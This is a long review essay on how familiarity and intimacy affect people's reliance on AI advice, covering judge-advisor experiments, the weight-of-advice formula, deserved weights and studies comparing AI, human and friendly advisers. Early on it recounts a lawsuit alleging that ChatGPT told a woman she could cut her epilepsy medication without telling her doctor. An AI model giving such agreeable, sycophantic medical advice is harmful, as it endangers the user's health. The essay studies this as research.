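# How intimacy and familiarity distort users' reliance on AI advice

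## How is reliance on an adviser measured, and how much is the right amount?

Research on advice-taking examines how people revise a judgement after hearing someone else's. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with human advisers, and researchers now apply the same methods to conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, note that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. Many people ask the same system such questions every day. It answers in a friendly tone and may use what they tell it in later conversations. To test whether this closeness gives an AI more influence than its accuracy deserves, researchers need a measure of influence and a standard for the right amount.

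An October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns an extreme case. The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died of a seizure, alleges that ChatGPT coached her on lowering the dose of her epilepsy medication. According to Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, which draws on the complaint and *New York Times* reporting, Wan started using ChatGPT in 2023 and by 2025 was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. She told the chatbot that she saw it "as a friend" and asked it about both relationships and medicine. When she asked whether the two of them could cut her pills without telling the doctor, ChatGPT reportedly replied that she absolutely could.

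Even if every detail is accurate, the case cannot show how much the friendship added. Wan's question about the pills already contained the plan, and nobody knows what she would have done without the reply, or after the same reply from an unfamiliar source. Similarly, *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Robert Levine left most steps of a house sale to ChatGPT and beat every estate agent's estimate by $100,000. That outcome does not show whether he was right to rely on the chatbot so heavily or just lucky.

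### A judge-advisor trial

Psychologists measure reliance on advice with the judge-advisor experiment. One person, the judge, commits to an estimate, receives an estimate from an adviser, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter compares the judge's first and final answers to see what the advice changed.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version with 30 undergraduates. A computer first asked each student for the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. It then showed each question again, with the student's own answer (1905, in Yaniv's illustration) and that of an adviser identified only by a letter (1830). The computer had drawn the advice at random from fifty estimates given by earlier respondents. The student then gave a final date for each event and earned a one-shekel bonus for each final answer that was better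 than average. The students never saw the correct dates, so they could not learn which advisers were reliable.

The standard measure of reliance in such a trial is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which a judge first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who settles halfway between the two estimates scores 0.5. The average weight given to unfamiliar human advisers is usually well below 0.5. In the Suez example, a weight of 0.48 would have given the true date, 1869, even though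 the first estimate and the advice were both decades off.

The weight of advice works only when the first estimate and the advice differ and the final answer falls somewhere between them, as it did in more than 95% of Yaniv's cases. When an adviser agrees with the judge, the formula divides by zero and the trial drops out of the analysis. The agreement may still have mattered a great deal, because it can turn a tentative plan into a settled one. The reply that Wan reportedly received was this kind of agreement, so a weight of advice could not have captured its effect.

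A larger limitation for studying intimacy is that the judge and adviser are usually strangers. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found that in the typical laboratory experiment, the two are anonymous to each other, share no past, expect no future contact, and finish within minutes. This anonymity makes the experiments easier to control, but it also removes what sets a daily AI companion apart from a stranger, so researchers who want to study closeness have to add it deliberately.

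### Trust, reliance, familiarity and intimacy

The weight of advice measures reliance, which is what people do with advice. Trust is an attitude towards the adviser, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. One can be high while the other is low. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, point out that some people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, and that others may have to rely on a system they trust little.

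Jones and colleagues found a gap between students' stated and actual reliance on an AI assistant. Undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with the assistant. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 61% of this group still chose the assistant's answer. Yet in the exit survey, the group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Each student had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the assistant's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests. Even so, using the questionnaire alone would have been misleading about the students' behaviour.

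Other studies find a loose connection between trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even that figure calls for caution, because the correlation turned negative within the separate explanation conditions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of hallucinations and shallow reasoning, yet relied heavily on AI, in part because they found it socially easier to approach than a human expert. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence of a rise in reliance, and expressing scepticism does little to protect users from relying on AI too much.

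Familiarity should also be distinguished from intimacy. Familiarity is experience of an adviser gained through repeated contact, while intimacy is felt closeness, including personal disclosure and the sense of being known. Either can exist without the other, since a driver may feel nothing for a navigation app after using it for ten years, and a traveller may confide in a stranger on a night train. Wan's 1,500 messages a week are a sign of familiarity, and her calling the chatbot a friend is a sign of intimacy.

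The difference between familiarity and affection matters because only familiarity can provide evidence of an adviser's accuracy. Someone who has checked an adviser's answers a hundred times has grounds for giving them more or less weight, depending on how often they were right. But an adviser who knows a person's circumstances may also give that person better advice, so closeness and accuracy can rise together. Judging whether closeness distorts reliance therefore requires a definition of how much weight an adviser deserves.

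### The weight an adviser deserves

Suppose that judge and adviser both answer many questions of one kind, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their errors then average out to zero, and statisticians call the estimates unbiased. Let sJ be the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's errors, sA the spread of the adviser's, and r the correlation between the two, which is positive when judge and adviser tend to miss in the same direction. If the judge gives the advice weight w, the final estimate is (1 − w) times the first estimate plus w times the advice, and its error variance, or average squared error, is

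V(w) = (1 − w)²·sJ² + w²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sJ·sA

As w grows, less of the judge's error remains and more of the adviser's comes in. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight at which V is smallest:

w* = (sJ² − r·sJ·sA) / (sJ² + sA² − 2r·sJ·sA)

This is the deserved weight. The idea comes from forecasting. Bates and Granger proposed it in 1969 for pairs of forecasts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the general version for any number of forecasts, which reduces to the formula above when there are two.

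With independent errors (r = 0), the formula simplifies to sJ² / (sJ² + sA²). Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reached the same result for judge-advisor experiments by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely. In their example, the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, so the advice should get a weight of 0.75. Two people of equal ability should get equal weight. Even a much worse adviser should get a little weight if the errors are independent, because some of the adviser's errors will cancel the judge's.

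The table shows the error variance of the final estimate when a judge is paired with each adviser, where the advisers differ in quality. The judge's errors have a spread of 10, so their variance without advice is 100. The judge's and adviser's errors are independent.

| Weight of advice | Adviser's spread 5 (deserves 0.8) | Adviser's spread 10 (deserves 0.5) | Adviser's spread 20 (deserves 0.2) |
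|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 68 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 58 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 52 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 50 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 68 | 260 |
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 400 |

An adviser as good as the judge can halve the error variance, from 100 to 50, when given a weight of 0.5. Giving that adviser too little weight (0.3) or too much (0.8) loses part of the gain, but either is still far better than having no adviser. Too much weight does more harm when the adviser's errors have twice the judge's spread. The error variance then falls to 80 at the best weight, 0.2, but is back to 100 at 0.4, and at 0.5 the judge would have done better alone.

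It is no accident that the benefit runs out at 0.4, twice the deserved weight. V(w) is a parabola with its lowest point at w*. At w = 0 its height is the judge's unaided error variance, and by symmetry it climbs back to the same height equally far beyond the minimum, at 2w*. In algebra,

V(w) = sJ² − D·w·(2w* − w)

where D is the denominator of the formula for w*. The subtracted term is the benefit of the advice, and it is zero at w = 0 and again at w = 2w*. For an adviser as accurate as the judge the break-even point is 1, so even complete adoption does no net harm. For a more accurate adviser it lies above 1, and no weight between 0 and 1 can leave the judge worse off than alone. Only an adviser less accurate than the judge can do that, and this is true whatever the correlation between their errors.

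Suppose that a friendly manner raises a user's weight of advice from 0.3 to 0.5. With an adviser whose spread is 5, error variance drops from 51 to 31. With a spread of 10, it drops slightly, from 58 to 50. With a spread of 20, it rises from 85 to 125. Because the same increase in weight can reduce or increase error, an experiment showing that people follow a warm AI more closely establishes influence, but establishing harm also requires measuring accuracy. Closeness might even help, because people commonly give advice less weight than it deserves, a pattern psychologists call egocentric discounting.

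Bednarik and Schultze's model lets the judge misjudge the ratio of the two error variances. With the numbers above, a judge who believes that the adviser's spread is about 12, when it is really 20, will give the advice a weight of 0.4 and lose its entire benefit. Fondness for an adviser would be enough to cause this loss if it made the adviser's errors seem that much smaller.

The calculation rests on assumptions that may not hold for real advice, the most important being that the adviser's errors are independent of the judge's. If the adviser with a spread of 20 has errors that correlate at 0.5 with the judge's, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty sources, the deserved weight falls from 0.2 to zero. With two equally accurate parties and the same correlation, the deserved weight is still 0.5, but the error variance falls only to 75. Advice that an AI shades towards the user's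 own view also has correlated errors, because it partly repeats the user's estimate. A systematic bias in the adviser lowers the deserved weight too. If the errors are independent and the judge is unbiased, a constant error of size b adds b² to the adviser's error variance in the formula. Finally, squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is seldom true of a dose of medicine. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on such asymmetries.

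The average weight of advice can also hide differences in how judges use advice, and these differences affect accuracy. Himmelstein and Budescu stress that weights typically cluster at 0 and 1, with the rest in between, so on any given trial many judges choose one of the two answers while others blend them. If the judge and adviser again each have a spread of 10, a judge who moves 30% of the way toward the advice on every question has an error variance of 58. A judge who adopts the advice outright on a random 30% of questions and ignores it on the rest has the same average weight but an error variance of 100, the same as with no adviser. Choosing improves accuracy only if the judge can tell which answer is better.

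The weight that advice deserves depends on the judge, the adviser and the kind of question, and it is an average over many cases. Experimenters can calculate it because they know the correct answers, but someone asking a chatbot at home usually cannot. A single good or bad outcome, such as Levine's house sale, is little help in estimating it.

### When an answer is simply right or wrong

Much advice can't be followed partway, such as a judgment about whether a mole is cancerous. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that an inaccurate numerical suggestion can still improve a worse first guess, but a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can't.

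Researchers need two rates for such questions: how often the judge follows the adviser when the adviser is right (acceptance of correct advice) and how often the judge follows it when it is wrong (acceptance of wrong advice). A person who always follows the advice scores 100% on both, and one who never follows it scores zero on both, so neither shows any judgement about the advice. Calibrated reliance, which rises and falls with the accuracy of the advice, appears as a gap between the two rates.

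An experiment on used-car prices illustrates why a single rate is not enough to measure reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with help from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. The fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants who saw the fuller display were more willing to agree with the AI, but hardly better at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice.

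Accuracy improved only because the AI was usually right. With two possible answers, overall accuracy is

p × (acceptance of correct advice) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

where p is the share of questions on which the adviser is right. If both rates rise by the same amount, accuracy goes up when p is above one half and down when it is below. Had the AI in the car experiment been right on only 25% of the listings, and had people accepted its advice at the same rates, the fuller display would have cut their accuracy from 49.8% to 45.9%. This is the break-even lesson again in another form. A change that moves both rates equally has made people more compliant, and whether it helps them depends on the adviser.

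Researchers must also choose which cases to count. Participants in the car experiment saw the AI's verdict before deciding anything, so some of their "acceptance" was agreement they would have reached on their own. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter approach, first proposed in 2023, that records a first answer and then counts only the cases in which it conflicts with the advice. It separately measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. Nearly all the papers in their review collect a first answer, but only about half use this approach. The rest compare final decisions with the advice, so they cannot distinguish people who were influenced by it from people who already agreed with it.

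In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter count to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answer in both situations. The AI disagreed and was right in 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13. Advice therefore corrected about seven answers in every 100 and spoiled between two and three. Adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have corrected 21 and spoiled 13, a net gain of eight, compared with the four to five that people gained by using their own judgement.

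Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the common definition of over-reliance as accepting wrong advice leads to contradictions. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI would do alone seems to be relying on it too little. Yet researchers who look at the same data may find that most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's errors, and call it over-reliance. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own, and compare it with the rate for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They then divide the shortfall in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

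Someone who cannot tell an adviser's good answers from its bad ones, but knows that the adviser is usually right when they disagree, does well to follow it every time, even though this means accepting all of its mistakes. Acceptance of wrong advice is still worth measuring, because those are the cases in which people are harmed, but it is evidence about calibration only when considered alongside acceptance of correct advice. Both rates are also needed to tell whether a user who grows fond of an AI follows its advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, or has stopped checking and lost the ability to pick out its errors.

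### Questions with no correct answer

People also ask an AI questions that may have no true answer, such as whether to forgive a friend or which of two flats they would be happier in. An experimenter can still calculate the weight of advice as before, by having someone rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 100, hear advice and rate it again. But the deserved weight depends on sJ and sA, which are spreads around a true value. Without a true value, the deserved weight cannot be calculated, and there is no wrong advice for anyone to accept.

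*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites findings that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but also earlier work in which AI advice swayed people's moral judgements even though the advice was inconsistent. That inconsistency is one basis for criticising their reliance. If an AI recommends opposite courses to different people facing the same dilemma, and both groups follow it, at least one group is being influenced by something other than the merits of the case. Another test is to keep the wording of the advice the same and vary only how close people feel to the adviser. If closeness changes their decisions, they can be asked whether they think it should have. This standard comes from people's own values and is less exact than an error variance.

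Many personal questions mix the two kinds. A patient is the judge of how much a drug's side effects bother them, but how much a lower dose raises the risk of a seizure is a matter of fact. An adviser can be more or less accurate about that risk, and so deserve more or less weight. Other questions have answers that nobody ever learns. Jones and colleagues give historical, interpersonal and political disputes as examples that may never be decisively resolved. For some of these, the advice deserves a particular weight in principle, but neither the user nor an experimenter can work out what it is.

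## How much weight do people give to human and AI advisers they do not know?

Most judge-advisor experiments pair people with advisers they have never met, so they provide a baseline for measuring the effect of closeness. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, cite a meta-analysis that put the average weight of advice at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The best weight for an equally accurate adviser with independent errors is 0.5, so the average judge discounts advice. However, a judge who always moved 39% of the way toward the advice, instead of 50%, would have only about 5% more error variance.

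In the meta-analysis, what judges had heard about the adviser had the strongest influence on how much weight they gave the advice. They gave an average weight of 0.32 to advisers who seemed likely to give poor advice, 0.37 to those with a neutral description and 0.48 to apparent experts. Age, gender and how individualistic the judge's culture was had no detectable effect. When judges knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with one correct answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. People ask chatbots many subjective and uncertain questions, so they may initially give the answers more weight than the overall average suggests.

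### Declining, adopting and compromising

Few judges move the average 39% of the way towards the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking in two stages. The judge first decides, with little effort, whether to decline the advice, adopt it outright or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then makes the harder decision of how far to move. Any cue about the adviser can affect either decision, and the average weight alone is not enough to tell which.

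Helmer, Ventura and colleagues' *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, found that people most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted advice outright. The studies varied a great deal, however, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

If closeness raised the average weight from 0.39 to 0.49, every judge might have moved a little further towards the advice, or one in ten might have switched from ignoring it to copying it.

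### A game show with real money

Laboratory studies usually involve students, trivia and small bonuses. Løhre and Halkjelsvik examined whether people also discount advice when more is at stake, using five seasons of the Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). Contestants estimated quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and won a round if they came closer than the average of the viewers playing along at home. In each game they could ask once for advice from friends or family, once for advice from celebrities in the studio, and once for the average answer from their home town. By the final round, the pot averaged about a month's Norwegian salary.

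The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.64), so they showed no egocentric discounting. They adopted the advice completely in 22% of cases and rejected it completely in 12%. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik use for comparison, people adopted advice 2% to 13% of the time and rejected it 25% to 60% of the time.

In the final round, the weight contestants gave to advice was unrelated to the amount of money in the pot, so high stakes may not explain why they didn't discount it. Contestants had also asked for the advice, often received it face to face and had to respond on national television, where ignoring their helpers might look rude. Every source of advice also combined several people's views, and a group's estimate usually deserves more weight than an individual's. Discounting can therefore disappear outside the laboratory,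 but we can't tell which feature of the show removed it.

The extra weight did not make the contestants more accurate. In 117 of 147 cases, the contestant and adviser both guessed too high or both guessed too low, so averaging their estimates cancelled little error. The final answers were off by about 22% of the response scale, and would have been off by 21% or 22% if the contestants had ignored all advice, always split the difference or always copied the adviser.

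### Why people discount advice

One explanation for why people discount advice, which Yaniv has defended, is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's number. This fits the finding that people take more advice when they know little about a subject or find the question difficult. If this explanation is right, people should discount advice less when the adviser explains its reasoning.

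Another explanation is that people think too highly of their own judgement. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), in which participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus. Some chose between a statistical model and another person, and others between the model and themselves. The preference for the model was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Participants chose before they had formed an estimate or seen the information for it, so they had no private reasons to draw on and must have been favouring themselves as forecasters.

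Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, varied how close a forecast had to be to earn a bonus. When the margin was generous, people became more confident in their own forecasts and less willing to use a model's, although their confidence in the model had not changed.

Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that discounting advice is sensible and looks like a mistake only in the laboratory, where experimenters normally supply honest advice. In ordinary life, some advisers are careless and others want to mislead, so a person who trusts them all equally can come to serious harm. Jaquiery's evolutionary simulations suggest that a standing preference for one's own information could develop under such conditions, though they show only that this is possible.

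Jaquiery also tested whether people discount advice according to the adviser's apparent intentions. Seventeen participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. They were told that one would always give its best advice and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but the same process generated both sets of advice. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trustworthy adviser and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. The sample was tiny, but an earlier study with the same design had produced the same result.

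Participants' first guesses were wrong by about 19 years on average, and the advice by about 8. If the spreads of these errors were in the same proportion, the best weight for the advice was around 0.85. Participants gave the supposedly honest adviser less weight than that and the suspect one even less, so believing in an adviser's goodwill brought them closer to the best weight.

An adviser who seems to be a friend should have a similar effect, since the judge has less reason to suspect a trick. Whether this helps depends on the adviser's accuracy. A well-meaning friend can be wrong about medicine, and a chatbot can produce friendly sentences whether or not its facts are right. For an adviser whose errors are spread twice as widely as the judge's, the average weight of 0.39 is already almost at the break-even point, so any further trust would do net harm.

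If Jaquiery is right, friendship could stop users from discounting advice without making them over-rely on it. A user who stopped suspecting an accurate adviser would give its advice the weight it deserved. They would give it more only if they also overestimated the adviser's accuracy.

### From algorithm aversion to algorithm appreciation

Psychologists long believed that people distrust advice from machines, even though a statistical model, unlike a human adviser, has no motives to suspect. They often cite Dietvorst and colleagues as proof. In that paper's five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done or how many airline passengers had departed from each US state. They then chose whether a human's forecasts or a model's would determine their bonus. The human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for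 the passengers.

Participants who had watched the model forecast and err were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of most groups who had seen it beat the human. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Watching a human make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called the reluctance to use a model after seeing it err "algorithm aversion".

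As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in these studies who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The aversion came from seeing the model make errors, so it is weak evidence of how people treat a machine they do not know.

Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. People estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it supposedly came from other people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues named this preference algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

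In their reanalysis, Himmelstein and Budescu found that the algorithm label alone made people more likely to give up their own estimate and adopt the advice outright. It did not make those who compromised move further toward the advice.

Even so, people gave the algorithm too little weight. The advice in these experiments was an average of many people's estimates, which should usually get much more than half the weight, and in the photograph task it was only a pound off the true figure. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

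### Advice that overlooks the individual

Longoni and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people resist algorithms because they feel that algorithms don't account for what is unique about them. A patient may accept that a program is right about most people but doubt that it is right about them. This would help explain why people welcome machine advice on some subjects and reject it on others.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI to humans when they thought the AI was more capable and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations). When either condition was not met, they preferred humans by a larger margin (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's summary of the work gives forecasting sales and dating paintings as tasks on which people tend to favour AI.

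These figures combine attitudes with behaviour, and the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's stated preference for one kind of adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice. The figures are therefore better evidence of which adviser people would pick than of how much weight they would give its advice.

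If people resist AI because it seems to treat everyone alike, a system that remembers them removes the objection. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, show with a formal model how strong the effect could be. A judge combines a prior opinion, an adviser's recommendation and a recommendation from a personal AI, weighting each by its perceived precision. If the prior has precision 1, the adviser rA and the personal AI rP, the AI's weight is

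rP / (1 + rA + rP)

If all three are equally precise, each gets a third of the weight. Suppose the judge thinks that a share η of the uncertainty concerns their own circumstances, and that only the personal AI has access to these. The same formula then applies, with (1 − η)rA in place of the adviser's precision and [1 + η(1 − η)rA]rP in place of the AI's. If η is one half and all three are still equally precise, the AI's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and the adviser's falls to 0.18.

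The calculation depends only on what the judge believes. If the AI knows nothing useful about the person, its weight rises just the same.

### Personal AI, company AI and human experts

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 participants played city managers for a university course assignment. In each round they forecast a quantity, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, received advice and revised their forecast. The advice supposedly came from the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, but the researchers had written all of it beforehand. Only the label made the second adviser personal, so the experiment measures how people treat such an adviser before they have any history with it.

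Each source gave advice alone in two rounds. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weights in two ways.

| Source of advice | Pooled weight (95% confidence interval) | Average of participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The two methods rank the sources differently. The pooled weight is the single number that best fits all the revisions, so rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast count for more. A judge who moves 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away, and 1 unit towards advice that is 10 units away, has an average weight of 0.40 but a pooled weight of 0.69. The higher pooled figures suggest that participants moved a larger share of the distance when the advice was far from their own forecast.

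The experiment gives no good reason to think that people favour one source over another, because the intervals are wide and the ranking reverses depending on the method. Participants also all met the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so even a clear difference could have come from the order or the tasks. When both AIs gave advice at once, participants gave a weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI's advice and 0.28 to the personal AI's.

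In later rounds, participants often went without advice when it took effort to get. When they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes this fell to 25%, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it when a code was required. An adviser's influence therefore depends partly on how often people see its advice, which the weight of advice does not measure. People are likely to see advice more often from an assistant they already have open all day.

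### Too little weight or too much?

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied advice given in live conversation rather than as a number on a screen. They asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. People rated it as much more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and more convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers.

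Yet donations hardly differed. They averaged £25.80 among people who talked to the chatbot, £28.30 among those who talked to a person and £30.40 among those who got no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. People may have given the chatbot's advice some weight. When the chatbot and the human advisers suggested an amount, both suggested about £36, so donations would probably be similar even if people followed one more closely than the other. Still, this is another case of high ratings without a visible change in behaviour.

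People mostly give accurate AI too little weight on questions where researchers can check the answers. Logg and colleagues' participants moved their answers less than halfway towards almost perfect advice. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets would have done better to adopt the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it. Conversation may be reducing this underweighting, since Jones and colleagues measured 83% reliance on an AI adviser and 65% on a human one.

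But people can underweight good advisers and overweight bad ones at the same time. In the meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments, people gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers who seemed poor and only 0.48 to those who seemed expert. The weights advisers deserve can differ by far more, like the 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier table. A user who gave those two advisers 0.48 and 0.32 would rely too little on the first and too much on the second, even before feeling close to either.

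## Do people give more weight to friends than their advice deserves?

Friends seem to have somewhat more influence than strangers, but the evidence is limited. There is even less evidence that they have too much influence, because most studies of close relationships measure either influence or accuracy, not both. The studies do show fairly well that closeness makes people more confident in their judgements about someone without making those judgements much more accurate. If that confidence carries over to advice, people will give some friends too much weight.

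### Friends, colleagues and strangers

Kämmer and colleagues list friendship among the factors that make people use advice more. But they group it with similarity between the adviser and the person advised, and the laboratory studies they cite for this group are about which films or music someone would enjoy. A friend with similar tastes is a sensible guide to films, so these studies are weak evidence about how people treat friends' advice on matters of fact.

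Liking also affects whom people ask for advice. In an experiment that Kämmer and colleagues describe, participants said they would choose advisers mainly for their competence, but in practice they were more likely to ask those who had expressed positive feelings towards them.

Wagner and Zhang (2014), in *What's Friends' Advice Worth?*, compared friends with strangers. They asked 156 online workers to imagine being either 75% or 25% confident that a product suited their needs. The workers then gave their new confidence after hearing from a knowledgeable friend, and again after hearing from a knowledgeable but more distant person, such as a stranger. Among those who started at 75% and heard from both a friend and a stranger, the friend's doubts lowered average confidence to 52.9% and the stranger's to 54.5%. The friend's encouragement raised it to 84.5% and the stranger's to 82.8%.

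None of these differences was significant when Wagner and Zhang compared averages, but a rank-based test found significant differences in 5 of 12 comparisons between friends and others. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The direction of the advice mattered more than its source. When friends' advice raised people's confidence in the product, the average increase was 19 points, compared with an average decrease of 11 points when it lowered their confidence.

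The friend in this experiment was imaginary, so most of what defines a real friendship was missing. There was also no correct answer about whether the product suited the participants, so the results could not have shown that people give friends' advice too much weight, even if friends had been far more persuasive.

In another laboratory study that Kämmer and colleagues review, pairs of real friends discussed a problem. People were more likely to use advice if it seemed feasible and effective and their friend gave it politely. The content of the advice may have mattered more than who gave it.

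Psychologists have also tested prior relationships in a judge-advisor experiment with expert advisers. They compared five possible predictors of whether the judge would match the expert's answer: a prior relationship, the judge's trust in the adviser, the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, and the judge's power to set the adviser's payment. Trust and confidence both correlated with matching, but in a stepwise regression on all five, which keeps only the predictors that improve the fit, only the adviser's confidence was significant.

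This result counts against a large effect of friendship but does not rule out a smaller one. Stepwise regression tends to drop a predictor that overlaps with one already in the model. If advisers spoke more confidently to people they knew, some of the relationship's influence would be attributed to confidence. Accuracy also dropped out, which is worrying because it is the only one of the five predictors that judges should have followed.

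An experiment with auditors provides better evidence that closeness can distort reliance. *How Do Auditors Weight Informal Contrary Advice?* reports how auditors responded to advice from a colleague with whom they had a stronger or weaker social bond. Those who did not specialise in the subject weighted a distant colleague's advice by how well justified it was, but gave a close colleague's advice heavy weight regardless. The researchers call this a trust heuristic.

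Such blanket trust reduces the benefit of advice even when the average weight is about right. Suppose that half of a close colleague's advice is well justified and half is poorly justified, and that the two kinds deserve weights of 0.8 and 0.2, like the best and worst advisers in the earlier table. An auditor who used those weights would have an average error variance of 50, compared with 100 without advice. An auditor who gave all the advice a weight of 0.5 would have an average error variance of 78, losing more than half of the benefit.

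Specialists made the different mistake of discounting better-justified advice from close colleagues, even though they rated it as relatively good. The researchers suspect that specialists feel threatened when a close peer does well in their own field, but they call for further studies to test this. Closeness can therefore lead people to give less weight to good advice as well as more weight to bad advice. The experiment measured quality by how well the advice was justified, so it shows that closeness made auditors less sensitive to quality, but not how far the weight they gave advice was from what it deserved.

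### Feeling sure about someone

The non-specialists may have stopped weighing their close colleagues' reasons because they felt they already knew how good those colleagues' judgement was. Research on couples and roommates suggests that people's confidence in how well they know someone can grow faster than their actual knowledge of that person.

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied 57 dating couples. One partner answered questionnaires about their sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities. The other predicted the answers and rated how likely each prediction was to be right. The predicting partners were overconfident. On average, they thought they had exactly matched 22 of their partner's 37 activity ratings, but they had matched only 11. Those who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires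 but hardly more accurate. Confidence was clearly related to accuracy only for self-esteem.

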